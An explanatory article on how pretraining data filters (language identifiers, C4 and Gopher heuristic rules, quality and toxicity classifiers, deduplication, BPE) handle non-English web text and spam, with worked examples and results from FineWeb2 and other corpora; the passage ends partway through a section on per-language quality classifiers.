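# How pretraining data filters treat non-English web text and spam pages

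## How web pages become training text

A large language model learns by repeatedly predicting how a text continues. The documents it trains on are called the pretraining corpus, and most of them usually come from the public web. Raw web pages make poor training material because they contain menus, cookie notices and advertisements, many are duplicates, and some exist only to attract search traffic or to sell pornography and gambling. Developers therefore pass every page through a series of automatic filters that sort by language, form, quality and harmfulness.

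The best-known filters come from work on English. In other languages, a rule that recognises well-formed English prose can discard good text, and checks that would stop a page of English spam can miss a similar page of Chinese gambling slogans. Both mistakes change the text from which a model learns a language.

Companies rarely publish their filters in full. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that most lacked the scripts needed to repeat the filtering. Newer reports tend to describe their filtering only in general terms. Detailed knowledge comes from open projects, above all FineWeb, an English corpus that the company Hugging Face released in 2024 with its code and test models.

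### From crawl to corpus

A web page can enter a corpus only if a **crawler** has fetched it. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008, publishes a new snapshot about once a month. Its October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 TiB of uncompressed content.

**Text extraction** determines which parts of a page are kept as its text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that it kept too many menus and too much boilerplate. They instead extracted text from the original HTML with an open-source tool. When they trained otherwise identical models on the two versions, the model trained on their own extraction scored better. They also dropped any page whose web address was on a blocklist of adult sites.

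**Language identification** gives the page a language label and a confidence score. FineWeb uses fastText, a small classifier that works from short sequences of letters, and keeps a page if its score for English is at least 0.65. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of documents pass. If the cyclist had written in Swahili, this step would have removed the page from the English pipeline. The FineWeb2 corpus, FineWeb's multilingual counterpart, starts from the other 60%.

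**Heuristic rules** test whether text looks like ordinary prose. FineWeb removes a document if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Penedo and colleagues found these cut-offs by comparing a better and a worse version of the same snapshot on more than fifty statistics, looking for values that were more common in the worse version, and then training test models. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of tokens. They reflect English punctuation and layout habits, and such rules can make serious errors on text in other languages.

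A **quality classifier** scores how closely text resembles examples that someone has chosen as good. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, the same team had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small model to reproduce the ratings and kept pages scoring 3 or more, which cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Training a test model on the subset raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 33% to 37%. The classifier also increased the share of text about education and history and reduced the share about business, entertainment and travel. DCLM, another open English corpus, relies on a classifier that selects text resembling instructions and answers. Both classifiers were built and evaluated only for English, as Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual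 LLM Pretraining Data Selection*.

A **toxicity filter** decides whether text is too hateful, sexual or otherwise harmful to keep. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe one used for *Dolma*, an open English corpus of three trillion tokens. They trained two fastText classifiers on labelled online comments, one for hate and one for sexual and similar content, and deleted individual sentences that scored above a threshold. The older corpus C4 instead discards a whole page if it contains any word from a list, so a single swear word may remove a page about bicycle repair.

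Deduplication keeps one copy of a repeated text and removes the others. FineWeb uses MinHash, which splits each document into overlapping five-word sequences, computes 112 hash values (short numerical fingerprints) from them and arranges the values in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight values match in at least one group. If *s* is the share of five-word sequences that the two have in common, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% when *s* is 0.5, about 77% when it is 0.75 and more than 99.9% when it is 0.9.

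Removing more copies does not always leave better text. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated across all 96 snapshots at once, models trained on the result barely improved. In one of the oldest snapshots, the 10% of text that remained was worse than the 90% removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Deduplication keeps junk pages that are unlike any other page, while it removes copies of ordinary pages that recur from crawl to crawl. The team settled on deduplicating each snapshot separately.

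The order of the steps varies. FineWeb deduplicates between two rounds of heuristic rules, with 36 trillion tokens left after the first round, 20 trillion after deduplication and 15 trillion at the end. FineWeb2 deduplicates before it applies the rules, so that its developers could see the effect of each filtering experiment directly.

### Byte-pair encoding

Finally, a **tokenizer** cuts the remaining text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. The usual way to build its vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that starts from the smallest units and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new unit.

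A toy corpus of seven short texts shows the procedure. Three of the texts are 在线观看 ("watch online"), two are 在线 ("online"), one is 观看 ("watch") and one is 好看 ("good-looking"). Each character starts as its own token.

| Merge | Most frequent pair of neighbours | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 在 + 线 | 5 | 在线 |
| 2 | 观 + 看 | 4 | 观看 |
| 3 | 在线 + 观看 | 3 | 在线观看 |

After three merges, the whole phrase is one token, while 好看, which occurred once, is still two tokens. Developers run the same loop many thousands of times on real text. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma models has a vocabulary of around 250,000 tokens.

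A long phrase becomes a single token only if it was very common in the text the developers used to build the tokenizer. Chinese puts no spaces between words, so an entire slogan can become one token, and anyone who can see the vocabulary can infer something about text the developers never released. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea directly to corpora in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*. They train a new BPE tokenizer on a small sample of a corpus, sort the resulting tokens by subject and count how often each occurs. With a 0.25% sample, the estimated share of each subject stayed close to the estimate from the full text.

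The method suits Chinese better than English. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on English pages, BPE mostly picked out single words and fragments of web addresses, because English spam tends to consist of phrases of several words. Inferring training data from a finished model's vocabulary requires even more care, since the tokenizer and the model may have been trained on different text. The open model in *Olmo 3* (2025), for instance, uses a tokenizer derived from one of OpenAI's.

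### Errors, thresholds and flag rates

Every filter removes some good text and keeps some bad text. Most filters compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better score. The **retention rate**, the share of documents or tokens that the filter keeps, measures how strict the filter is but does not show which error it makes more often.

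Suppose a quality classifier scores 1,000 pages, of which 800 are good and 200 are spam. Of the good pages, 600 are in language A and 200 are in language B. The filter removes every page that scores below a set threshold.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Good pages kept, of 800 | 720 | 560 |
| Spam pages kept, of 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Retention rate | 76% | 57% |
| Good pages in A removed, of 600 | 30 (5%) | 120 (20%) |
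| Good pages in B removed, of 200 | 50 (25%) | 120 (60%) |
| Ratio of flag rates, B to A | 5 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes a tenth of the good pages overall, but a quarter of those in language B and a twentieth of those in language A. The share of a group's texts that a filter marks for removal is the group's **flag rate**, so B's flag rate for good pages is five times A's. This ratio is hard to interpret without the two rates, because at 0.7 it falls to three even though B now loses more than half of its good pages and the gap between the languages doubles from 20 to 40 percentage points.

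Ratios between removal rates need caution because a filter can have a high ratio while removing few mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several filters over English pages from Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. A widely used word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, a ratio of 1.8. A classifier called profanity-check had a ratio above four, but it removed less than 1% of the mentions in either group.

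Measuring either error rate requires a sample of pages that people have labelled as good or bad, and such samples are scarce in smaller languages. Retention and flag rates are much easier to report because they do not require quality labels.

The choice of threshold often depends on how much text a developer needs. Soldaini and colleagues tested two thresholds for their toxicity filter, which removes sentences that score above the threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content. A threshold of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%, and generally produced a better model on their benchmarks. They still chose 0.4, because the stricter setting would have left them short of their target of two to three trillion tokens. Their filters for quality, toxicity and duplication overlapped very little in what they removed, so the combined loss was close to the sum of the individual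 losses.

Sabolčec and colleagues instead set the retention rate in advance, keeping the top-scoring 10% of documents in each language. The rate is the same whether spam makes up a small part of a language's web text or most of it.

A full filtering pipeline keeps very little web text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how much of a random sample of Common Crawl different filters kept. An English filter alone kept 28.2% of the tokens. The full set of language and heuristic rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier English corpus, kept 13%, and the complete DCLM recipe with its quality classifier kept 2.1%.

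The same experiment suggests that the discarded text may be useful. After enough passes over the data, models with at least 330 million parameters made better predictions when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of five filtered versions. Filtered data worked better for smaller models and shorter training runs. The main experiment used only 670 million tokens, and Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full pool of 240 trillion tokens might overtake training on filtered data at around 10³⁰ computing operations. They measured prediction mainly on English text, so the result does not show how well a model trained on unfiltered data would write Chinese or Swahili.

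### Common Crawl's languages and the corpora made from it

Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that English makes up 45.14% of Common Crawl and Chinese 5.19%, counting each page by its first language label. The labels come from Common Crawl's detector, which recognises 160 languages and assigns up to three to a document. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives similar shares of pages, 42.1% and 5.6%, and compares them with shares of the world's speakers, 18.5% for English and 14.3% for Chinese. Relative to its share of speakers, English's share of pages is more than twice as large, and Chinese's is well under half as large.

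The English share also depends on the detector and the unit. It is about 40% of documents at FineWeb's threshold, 38% of bytes at Dolma's looser threshold and 28% of tokens in the sample that Mohri and colleagues used. The token share is probably lower partly because a tokenizer built mainly on English splits other scripts into more pieces, which inflates their token counts.

Seven corpora recur in research on these filters. Zhang and colleagues describe the multilingual ones in most detail.

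| Corpus | Languages | Source | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | English | One Common Crawl snapshot from 2019 | Rules for lines and pages, a word blocklist, deduplication |
| mC4 | 101 | Common Crawl | The C4 recipe, extended to other languages |
| OSCAR | Many | Common Crawl's ready-made plain text | Light; its makers intend it as raw material |
| CulturaX | 167 | mC4 and OSCAR combined | New language labels, address and text rules, deduplication |
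| HPLT | Many | Internet Archive and Common Crawl, 2012–2024 | Language labels, deduplication, quality scores, filtering |
| FineWeb | English | 96 Common Crawl snapshots | Heuristic rules and deduplication |
| FineWeb2 | 1,868 pairs of language and script | Pages that FineWeb's English step rejected | FineWeb's rules, with thresholds for each language |

These corpora are not independent samples of the web. CulturaX, for example, is built from mC4 and OSCAR, so it can contain bad text from them that its own cleaning misses, and it cannot recover good text that both had already dropped.

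## Language labels and text rules designed on English

A pipeline can lose a good non-English page early on if the language identifier mislabels it or the heuristic rules misclassify it as non-prose. A wrong label can also cause the second error, because pipelines that adapt their rules to each language use the label to choose the rules.

### How a language identifier works

Most pipelines use a small language identifier that works from **character n-grams**, which are runs of a few neighbouring letters, such as "the" and "hen" in "then". The identifier learns from labelled text how strongly each n-gram indicates each language. For example, "ção" counts heavily towards Portuguese. A linear classifier such as fastText averages the contributions of all the n-grams on a page for each language, then converts these averages into scores that add up to one.

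A page might have totals of 3 for Portuguese, 1 for Galician and 0 for Spanish. The usual way to convert totals into confidences is to raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each total, then divide each result by the sum of all the results. Portuguese scores e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰), so the page is labelled Portuguese with a confidence of 0.84.

Developers then choose a threshold score for keeping a page. The multilingual corpus CC-100 kept pages with a score of at least 0.5, while *mT5* (2020), the paper that introduced mC4, gives a threshold of 0.7. C4 kept a page only if the probability of English was at least 0.99. The three corpora used different identifiers, so the thresholds are not directly comparable.

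A language identifier can assign a page only to a language it has a label for. CLD3, used for mC4, has 107 labels, and the version of fastText used for FineWeb has 176. A page in any other language either gets a low score and is removed, or is labeled as a closely related language. Larger neural identifiers exist, but Penedo and colleagues judged that they would take too much time and computing power to run over a whole crawl.

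### The base-rate problem

Language identifiers do well on test sets that contain similar amounts of text in each language, but the web has far more text in some languages than in others. In a crawl of a billion pages, only 10,000 might be in the target language. If an identifier labeled all 10,000 correctly but also gave the target label to 0.1% of the other pages, it would mislabel 999,990 pages. About 99% of the 1,009,990 pages with that label would then be in some other language.

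The general formula gives the identifier's **precision**, the share of pages under a label that belong there:

precision = *x* · recall / (*x* · recall + (1 − *x*) · *f*)

Here *x* is the language's share of the crawl, recall is the share of its pages that the identifier finds, and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of other pages that the identifier mislabels as that language. With perfect recall and *f* at 0.1%, precision is 99.9% on a test set where half the pages are in the target language. It falls to 98% for a language with 5% of the crawl, roughly the share of Chinese, and to 1% for the rare language above. To raise precision for the rare language to 50%, developers would need to cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to one page in 100,000.

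In *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), Caswell, Breiner and colleagues at Google trained identifiers for up to 1,629 languages and got good results on held-out test text. But when people checked the web text that the identifiers had collected, the labels were right only about 5% of the time for many of the smaller languages. The causes included imbalance between languages, the similarity of related languages, and differences between web text and training text.

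In practice, the mislabelled pages come mostly from larger languages that resemble the small one, not evenly from the whole web as in the calculation. Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, is related to Persian and uses the same script. When Penedo and colleagues asked native speakers to check 2,000 random pages labelled as Gilaki, only 2.1% were in the language.

### The 2021 audit of web corpora

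*Quality at a Glance* (2021) was an early check on the effects of such labelling. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers who together were proficient in about 70 languages. The team sampled up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora, each corpus being one language's portion of one of five public datasets. Volunteers marked every line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all. In the three datasets that paired sentences with translations, they also marked wrong translations.

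Fifteen of the 205 samples had no correct lines. Seven of these came from OSCAR and none from mC4. On average across the mC4 languages in the audit, 72% of lines were correct, 16% were in the wrong language and 11% were not language. When the team weighted each language by its size, the correct share rose to 93%, because the large languages were much cleaner than the small ones. In the Corsican sample, 33% of lines were correct and 48% were in another language, compared with 37% and 58% in the Shona sample.

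The team deliberately concentrated on the smallest languages, so these averages do not describe the datasets as a whole. Only one person rated each line, and where the team could not find a speaker of the language, volunteers used dictionaries and web searches. The team asked raters to be lenient, so the true quality was probably worse than rated.

The audit is now mainly of historical interest because developers have moved to newer corpora, although some of the same text remains in CulturaX.

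### Newer identifiers and thresholds

FineWeb2 replaced the older fastText identifier with GlotLID, which has 1,880 language labels. GlotLID labels the same language separately in each script, so Arabic in Arabic letters and Arabic in Latin letters get different labels. It also has labels for scripts it does not support and for common kinds of noise, such as text decoded with the wrong character encoding. Without these labels, it would assign such pages to a real language.

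Penedo and colleagues tested the change by training small language models of 1.46 billion parameters in nine languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish). For each language, they trained one model on pages chosen by the old identifier and another on pages chosen by GlotLID. The models trained on GlotLID's pages did better in the languages with more text and slightly worse in those with less. The team adopted GlotLID anyway because it covers many more languages.

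FineWeb2 also stopped using a single confidence threshold for all languages. A page in a language with a close relative tends to get a lower score even when the label is right, because the classifier gives part of the total score to the related language. FineWeb2 therefore sets each label's threshold at the median score of all pages with that label minus one standard deviation, with a minimum of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.9. The team compared this formula with the thresholds that gave the best test models.

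| Language | Best thresholds in tests | Threshold from formula | Data removed by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.88–0.90 | 0.88 | about 5% |
| Chinese | 0.90–0.94 | 0.74 | 15–20% |
| Hindi | 0.48–0.56 | 0.68 | 20–25% |
| Swahili | 0.19–0.54 | 0.30 | 64% |
| Thai | 0.90–0.96 | 0.90 | 3.5% |

The formula's threshold was in or very near the best range for seven of the nine languages, but not for Chinese or Hindi. Those two misses may not matter much. In Chinese, the best and worst thresholds gave combined benchmark scores only 0.7 points apart. In Hindi, scores rose and fell as the threshold increased, which suggests that some of the variation was noise. A threshold of 0.3 removed almost two-thirds of the text labelled as Swahili, and the model's score rose from 8.8 to 10.9.

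A threshold does little to remove pages in the wrong language that have high scores, so FineWeb2 adds a check based on whole words. For every word, it divides the word's count in one language by its count in all languages. A word that occurs 90 times in Gilaki text and 10 times elsewhere has a value of 0.9, above the cut-off of 0.85, so it goes on the Gilaki list. In about a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of pages contained no word from the language's own list. For these languages, FineWeb2 drops such pages unless the web address suggests the right language. The list for Nigerian Pidgin was short because the language shares so many words with English, but a page with no listed word is kept if its address contains "naija" or "pidgin".

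Native speakers labelled pages in three languages before and after this step.

| Language | Precision before | Precision after | Correct pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95% |
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 98% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 89% |

The word lists almost solved the problem for Bavarian but helped little with Moroccan Arabic, which was poorly represented in the identifier's training data. Even after the improvement, nearly three-quarters of the text labelled as Gilaki was in another language. The choice of labels can also remove dialects, as a later section explains.

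Clean reference text is hard to find for small languages, and errors in it carry over into the filters built from it. When the FineWeb2 team ran language identification, it first labeled two terabytes of text as Dagbani, a West African language with about a million native speakers. The finished Chinese part of FineWeb2 holds 2.4 terabytes. Most of the text labeled Dagbani was English and German. A filter using a list of common Dagbani words should have removed these pages, but the list itself contained English words. The team had built it from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had copied many English articles to translate later. After the team cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the filter removed more than 99% of the pages.

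Correctly labeled text can still lack variety. In 70% of FineWeb2's language-script pairs, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

### The C4 and Gopher rules

Once a page has a language label, pipelines check its form with heuristic rules. Many pipelines borrow these rules from two English-language projects. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced the C4 dataset and its rules for lines and pages. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, and a set of rules for whole documents.

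C4 keeps a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. It drops pages with fewer than five sentences. It also drops any page with a curly bracket, since curly brackets are common in code and rare in prose.

Gopher's rules require a document to have between 50 and 100,000 words, with a mean word length of three to ten characters. At least 80% of the words must contain a letter. The document must include at least two of eight English **stop words**, which are very common words with little meaning of their own: *the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have* and *with*. It can have at most one hash sign or ellipsis for every ten words. No more than 90% of its lines may start with a bullet point, and no more than 30% may end in an ellipsis. Another group of rules limits repeated lines and phrases, and these limits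 also serve as a crude test for spam.

These tests are reasonable for English, because menus rarely end in full stops and a list of search terms may contain no *the* or *of*. DeepMind trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on small samples of web text, with and without the quality rules applied. The models trained on the filtered text were much better at predicting text from three other sources.

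C4 was explicitly an English corpus, and DeepMind warns in its documentation against using Gopher's data to train multilingual models. Neither team proposed its rules for other languages, and problems arise when other developers reuse the rules on text in those languages.

Adapting English text rules to another language is sometimes fairly straightforward. *Cabrita* (2023) applied Gopher-style rules to the Portuguese part of mC4, with Portuguese stop words in place of English ones. About 22% of pages failed at least one rule, mostly because they were short or used few different words. Only 1.4% failed on mean word length and 1.1% on stop words. Portuguese separates words with spaces and ends sentences with the same marks as English, so the main change the rules needed was a new word list.

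### A Chinese and a Thai example

Here is an invented Chinese paragraph with five sentences of advice on cleaning a bicycle chain:

自行车骑久了,链条会变松,换挡也会不顺。先把车倒过来放稳,再用旧牙刷刷掉链条上的泥沙。擦干以后,在每一节链条上滴一点油,慢慢转动脚踏。多余的油要用布擦掉,不然很快又会沾上灰尘。如果链条还是经常掉,最好去店里量一下磨损程度。

It contains 99 Chinese characters and 12 punctuation marks, with no spaces. The sentences end in 。, which to a computer is a different character from the English full stop. Thai also runs words together but puts spaces between phrases, and it normally has no mark at the end of a sentence. This short invented text covers the same subject:

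โซ่จักรยานที่สกปรกทำให้เปลี่ยนเกียร์ยาก ควรล้างโซ่ทุกเดือน เช็ดให้แห้ง แล้วหยอดน้ำมันทีละข้อ

The table shows how the English rules apply to both. The middle column shows the Chinese paragraph again, split into about 68 real words, excluding punctuation.

| Rule | Chinese, split at spaces | Chinese, split into words | Thai, split at spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line ends in an English end mark | No: fails | No: fails | No: fails |
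| At least 3 words in a line | 1: fails | 68: passes | 4: passes |
| At least 5 sentences | 1 found: fails | 1 found: fails | 1 found: fails |
| 50 to 100,000 words | 1: fails | 68: passes | 4: fails |
| Mean word length of 3 to 10 characters | 111: fails | 1.5: fails | 22: fails |
| At least 80% of words contain a letter | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| At least 2 English stop words | 0: fails | 0: fails | 0: fails |

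A program that splits text at spaces treats a Chinese paragraph as one long word. Proper word splitting corrects the word count, but the paragraph still fails the rule on mean word length because its words are now too short. Developers therefore have to change the threshold as well as the word-splitting method.

The Thai text is too short to pass the length rules in any language. A longer Thai page in the same style would still fail the rules on line endings, stop words and word length. Splitting this text into words would fix the word-length failure, because it has about 21 words averaging 4.2 characters.

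Arabic avoids the worst of these failures because it has spaces between words and usually uses the same full stop as English. But it has its own question mark (؟), and Arabic text fails the English stop-word rule, as text in any other non-English language does.

### Replacement rules in mC4, Fanar and Jais 2

Many languages don't end sentences with English punctuation, so the developers of mC4 replaced the line-ending rule with a requirement that each page have at least three lines of 200 or more characters. MADLAD-400, another multilingual corpus, required four such lines, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024).

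Counting characters requires neither punctuation nor word splitting, but it favours scripts that need more characters to express the same idea. The Chinese paragraph above has 111 characters, while a plain English translation needs about 470, so only the English version would count as one of the three long lines.

Whether a page passes the rule also depends on its layout. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform*, show a well-written Arabic article that the rule would exclude because only one of its several paragraphs reaches 200 characters. (They attribute the rule to C4, but it comes from mC4.) They did not measure how many good Arabic articles the rule removes.

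Fanar, which the Qatar Computing Research Institute developed, uses 20 common measures of text quality that the team adapted to Arabic. The programs that compute them recognise right-to-left punctuation, marks for short vowels, joined letters and the digits that many Arabic texts use. To choose a threshold for a measure that runs from 0 to 1, the team divided its range into ten equal bands, read a hundred random documents from each band and decided where acceptable text began. In this way the team set a minimum of 0.2 for the share of distinct words in a document, which caught many repetitive advertisements. The method depends on the judgement of people who can read the language.

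*Jais 2* (2026) describes a different change, in a family of Arabic and English models from MBZUAI, Cerebras and Inception. The filters for the first Jais models rejected any document with even a little noise, while the new pipeline rejects only those that are mostly noise. It cleans the rest sentence by sentence and word by word, removes leftover code and very long web addresses, and then drops any document that the cleaning has left too short.

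The team assembled 624 billion Arabic tokens from this pipeline and additional curated collections. The models did well on Arabic benchmarks, but the team introduced the new rules along with a new tokenizer, architecture and data, and no published test isolates the rules' effect.

### How FineWeb2 sets thresholds for each language

Reading samples by hand is impractical for more than a thousand languages, so FineWeb2 adapts its rules automatically.

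The first step is to split text into words. Penedo and colleagues collected word splitters for as many languages as they could, including Chinese, Thai, Khmer and Tibetan. For a language without its own splitter, they used one from a related language in the same script, such as the Italian splitter for Sicilian.

Next, the pipeline builds a stop-word list from each language's Wikipedia, or from GlotLID's training text if there is no Wikipedia. The list includes every word above a minimum frequency instead of a fixed number of words, because one language may use several words where another uses one, as German does with *der*, *die* and *das* for English *the*. If fewer than eight words qualify, the pipeline lowers the minimum frequency. As in Gopher, a document must contain at least two words from the list to pass the filter.

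The last step is to adjust the numerical thresholds. Some stay the same in every language, such as the minimum of 50 words. For others, including mean word length and the share of lines without end punctuation, the team compared five ways of adapting an English threshold to another language.

An invented example shows how much the method matters. Suppose the average word length of English pages has a mean of 5 characters and a standard deviation of 0.8, and 1% of these pages fall below Gopher's minimum of 3. For Chinese pages, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The median equals the mean in both languages.

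| Method | How it sets the minimum | Minimum for Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | Leaves the threshold unchanged | 3 |
| MeanStd | Goes the same number of standard deviations (2.5) below the mean | 1.25 |
| MedianRatio | Keeps the same ratio to the median (0.6) | 0.9 |
| Quantile | Removes the same share of pages as in English | Value that 1% of pages fall below |
| 10Tail | Removes the most extreme 10% of pages | Value that 10% of pages fall below |

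The unchanged threshold would remove nearly all Chinese pages. The MedianRatio threshold would remove none, because a word cannot be shorter than one character.

The team tested the methods on three groups of rules: FineWeb's own rules, Gopher's quality rules and Gopher's repetition rules. They calculated thresholds from Wikipedia and from Common Crawl, and discarded any combination that removed nothing or in which a single rule removed over 75% of a language's data. They then trained a model for each remaining combination in each of the nine test languages, for a total of 207 models trained on 29 billion tokens each. Finally, they ranked the methods by benchmark score in each language and averaged the ranks, where 1 is the best possible average.

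| Group of rules | Best method | Its average rank | Rank without these rules | Rank with English thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb rules | 10Tail, from Wikipedia | 3.0 | 7.0 | Not tested |
| Gopher quality | Quantile, from Wikipedia | 3.2 | 6.3 | Not tested |
| Gopher repetition | MeanStd, from Common Crawl | 2.2 | 6.2 | 4.2 |

The team discarded the English thresholds for the first two groups before the training stage. It therefore compared English and adapted thresholds directly only for the repetition rules, where the adapted ones performed better.

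The team also ran larger tests, training models on 350 billion tokens with and without the final set of rules. Their combined score is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect result.

| Language | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 22.1 | 24.2 |
| Chinese | 20.9 | 22.5 |
| French | 18.0 | 21.9 |
| Russian | 20.1 | 22.3 |
| Thai | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Turkish | 19.3 | 20.7 |

The overall score rose in all six, but reading comprehension fell from 17.0 to 16.2 in Thai and from 17.8 to 15.5 in Turkish.

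The FineWeb2 team had tuned its pipeline on nine test languages, so it also tested the finished corpus on five others. Models trained on FineWeb2 beat those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of the 14 languages. In Japanese, FineWeb2 scored 21.8, against 18.0 for CulturaX and 13.6 for the second version of HPLT. In Indonesian, it lost to HPLT by 20.3 to 22.4. These comparisons test whole pipelines, which differ in much more than their thresholds. In some languages, a corpus designed by hand for that language beat FineWeb2, so automatic adaptation does not fully replace people who know the language.

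### Whether looser rules let in more junk

One objection to all these changes is that a rule that keeps good Chinese or Arabic pages will also keep bad ones. This applies most to Jais 2, whose developers deliberately kept documents that their old rules would have removed. They cleaned those documents but give no figures for how much junk remained.

The objection applies less well to FineWeb2, whose adapted rules are not especially loose. When each set was applied separately with the chosen thresholds, FineWeb's rules removed an average of 40% of the data, Gopher's quality rules 47% and Gopher's repetition rules 26%. With English thresholds, the repetition rules also removed 26% but produced worse models. Since the amounts were almost the same, the benefit of adapting the repetition rules, at least, came from removing different pages.

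The tests of language thresholds also show no general advantage for strict or loose settings. Swahili scores improved when the threshold removed most of the text. Hindi scored best when the threshold removed no more than 10% of the text, and its score fell from 9.8 to 8.7 when the threshold removed half.

While developing the original FineWeb, an English dataset, Penedo and colleagues tested a version of the line-ending rule that exempted any page on which no line ended in punctuation. Chinese pages would also qualify under a program that recognizes only English punctuation. The exemption cut the share of tokens removed from 10.1% to 5.8%, and the test model's average accuracy went from 42.85% to 42.72%. The difference in accuracy is small and may be chance. The result also may not apply to Chinese pages, because English pages without punctuation probably include more menus and lists than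 Chinese pages that use other marks.

Fanar's developers found junk that had passed their adapted rules, including advertisements and text written for search engines. They added a classifier for educational value, which removed roughly another 20% of the data. The low-scoring documents they inspected included advertisements and adult content. They did not run the uniform rules on the same pages, so nobody knows whether stricter rules would have caught this material. Rules about form have a limited chance of catching it, since an advertisement can have complete sentences, ordinary words and correct punctuation.

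## Quality classifiers in languages other than English

An advertisement can pass every rule about a text's form, so many developers add a quality classifier. (The next section covers classifiers built to catch spam.) The best-known quality classifiers are based on different ideas of what good text is.

### Three definitions of quality

CCNet, a multilingual cleaning pipeline that Facebook researchers released in 2019, treats text as good if it resembles Wikipedia. Its developers trained a simple language model on each language's Wikipedia. The model gives every word on a web page a probability based on the words just before it, and the page's **perplexity** combines these probabilities:

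perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. A model that gave four words equal probability at every step would also have a perplexity of 4. The filter treats pages with low perplexity as good. The method needs no labelled pages, so it works in any language with a reasonably large Wikipedia to train the model on.

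DCLM's classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles helpful answers. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* that the classifier's good examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and responses, and from popular posts on ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its bad examples are ordinary web pages. A page's score is the estimated probability that it belongs with the good examples.

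FineWeb-Edu's developers defined educational value in their instructions to Llama 3, which Sabolčec and colleagues reproduce. A page gets one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. It gets a third point if it suits a classroom and introduces ideas from a school curriculum. The fifth point requires a page free of "non-educational or complex content", so a university-level article can lose points for being difficult.

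Here is an invented forum reply to someone whose bicycle chain keeps slipping:

> Mine did that too lol. The chain stretches as it wears, so it stops sitting between the teeth and skips when you push hard. You can get a chain checker for a fiver. If it reads over 0.75, the chain's ready for the bin.

The three methods would probably treat it differently.

| Definition | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
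| Low perplexity under a Wikipedia model | Remove | Slang and direct advice are rare in Wikipedia |
| Resemblance to instructions and answers | Keep | It explains a cause simply and says what to do |
| Educational value of at least 3 | Remove | It is useful, but far from a school curriculum |

How a filter defines quality affects what a model learns. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained English models of one billion parameters on the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu corpora. The FineWeb-Edu model answered 69.7% of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 64.7% for the DCLM model. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 3.2% and the DCLM model 12.4%.

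A score for educational value can also miss bad writing. In an example from Sabolčec and colleagues, the language model Qwen3.5 gave a Danish page about a garden shrub three points, enough to pass FineWeb-Edu's threshold. The text contains a stray English possessive and other signs of clumsy machine translation, but the model's explanation described the page as coherent and well structured.

### One classifier per language

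The most direct way to extend a quality classifier to other languages is to train a new one for each. Messmer and colleagues did this for 20 languages to make FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered version of FineWeb2. As in DCLM, they defined good text by example, using exam questions, conversations with chatbots, and the Aya collections of instructions and answers, all of which exist in many languages. For each language, they combined up to 80,000 of these examples with an equal number of random FineWeb2 pages, which they assumed to be mostly poor.

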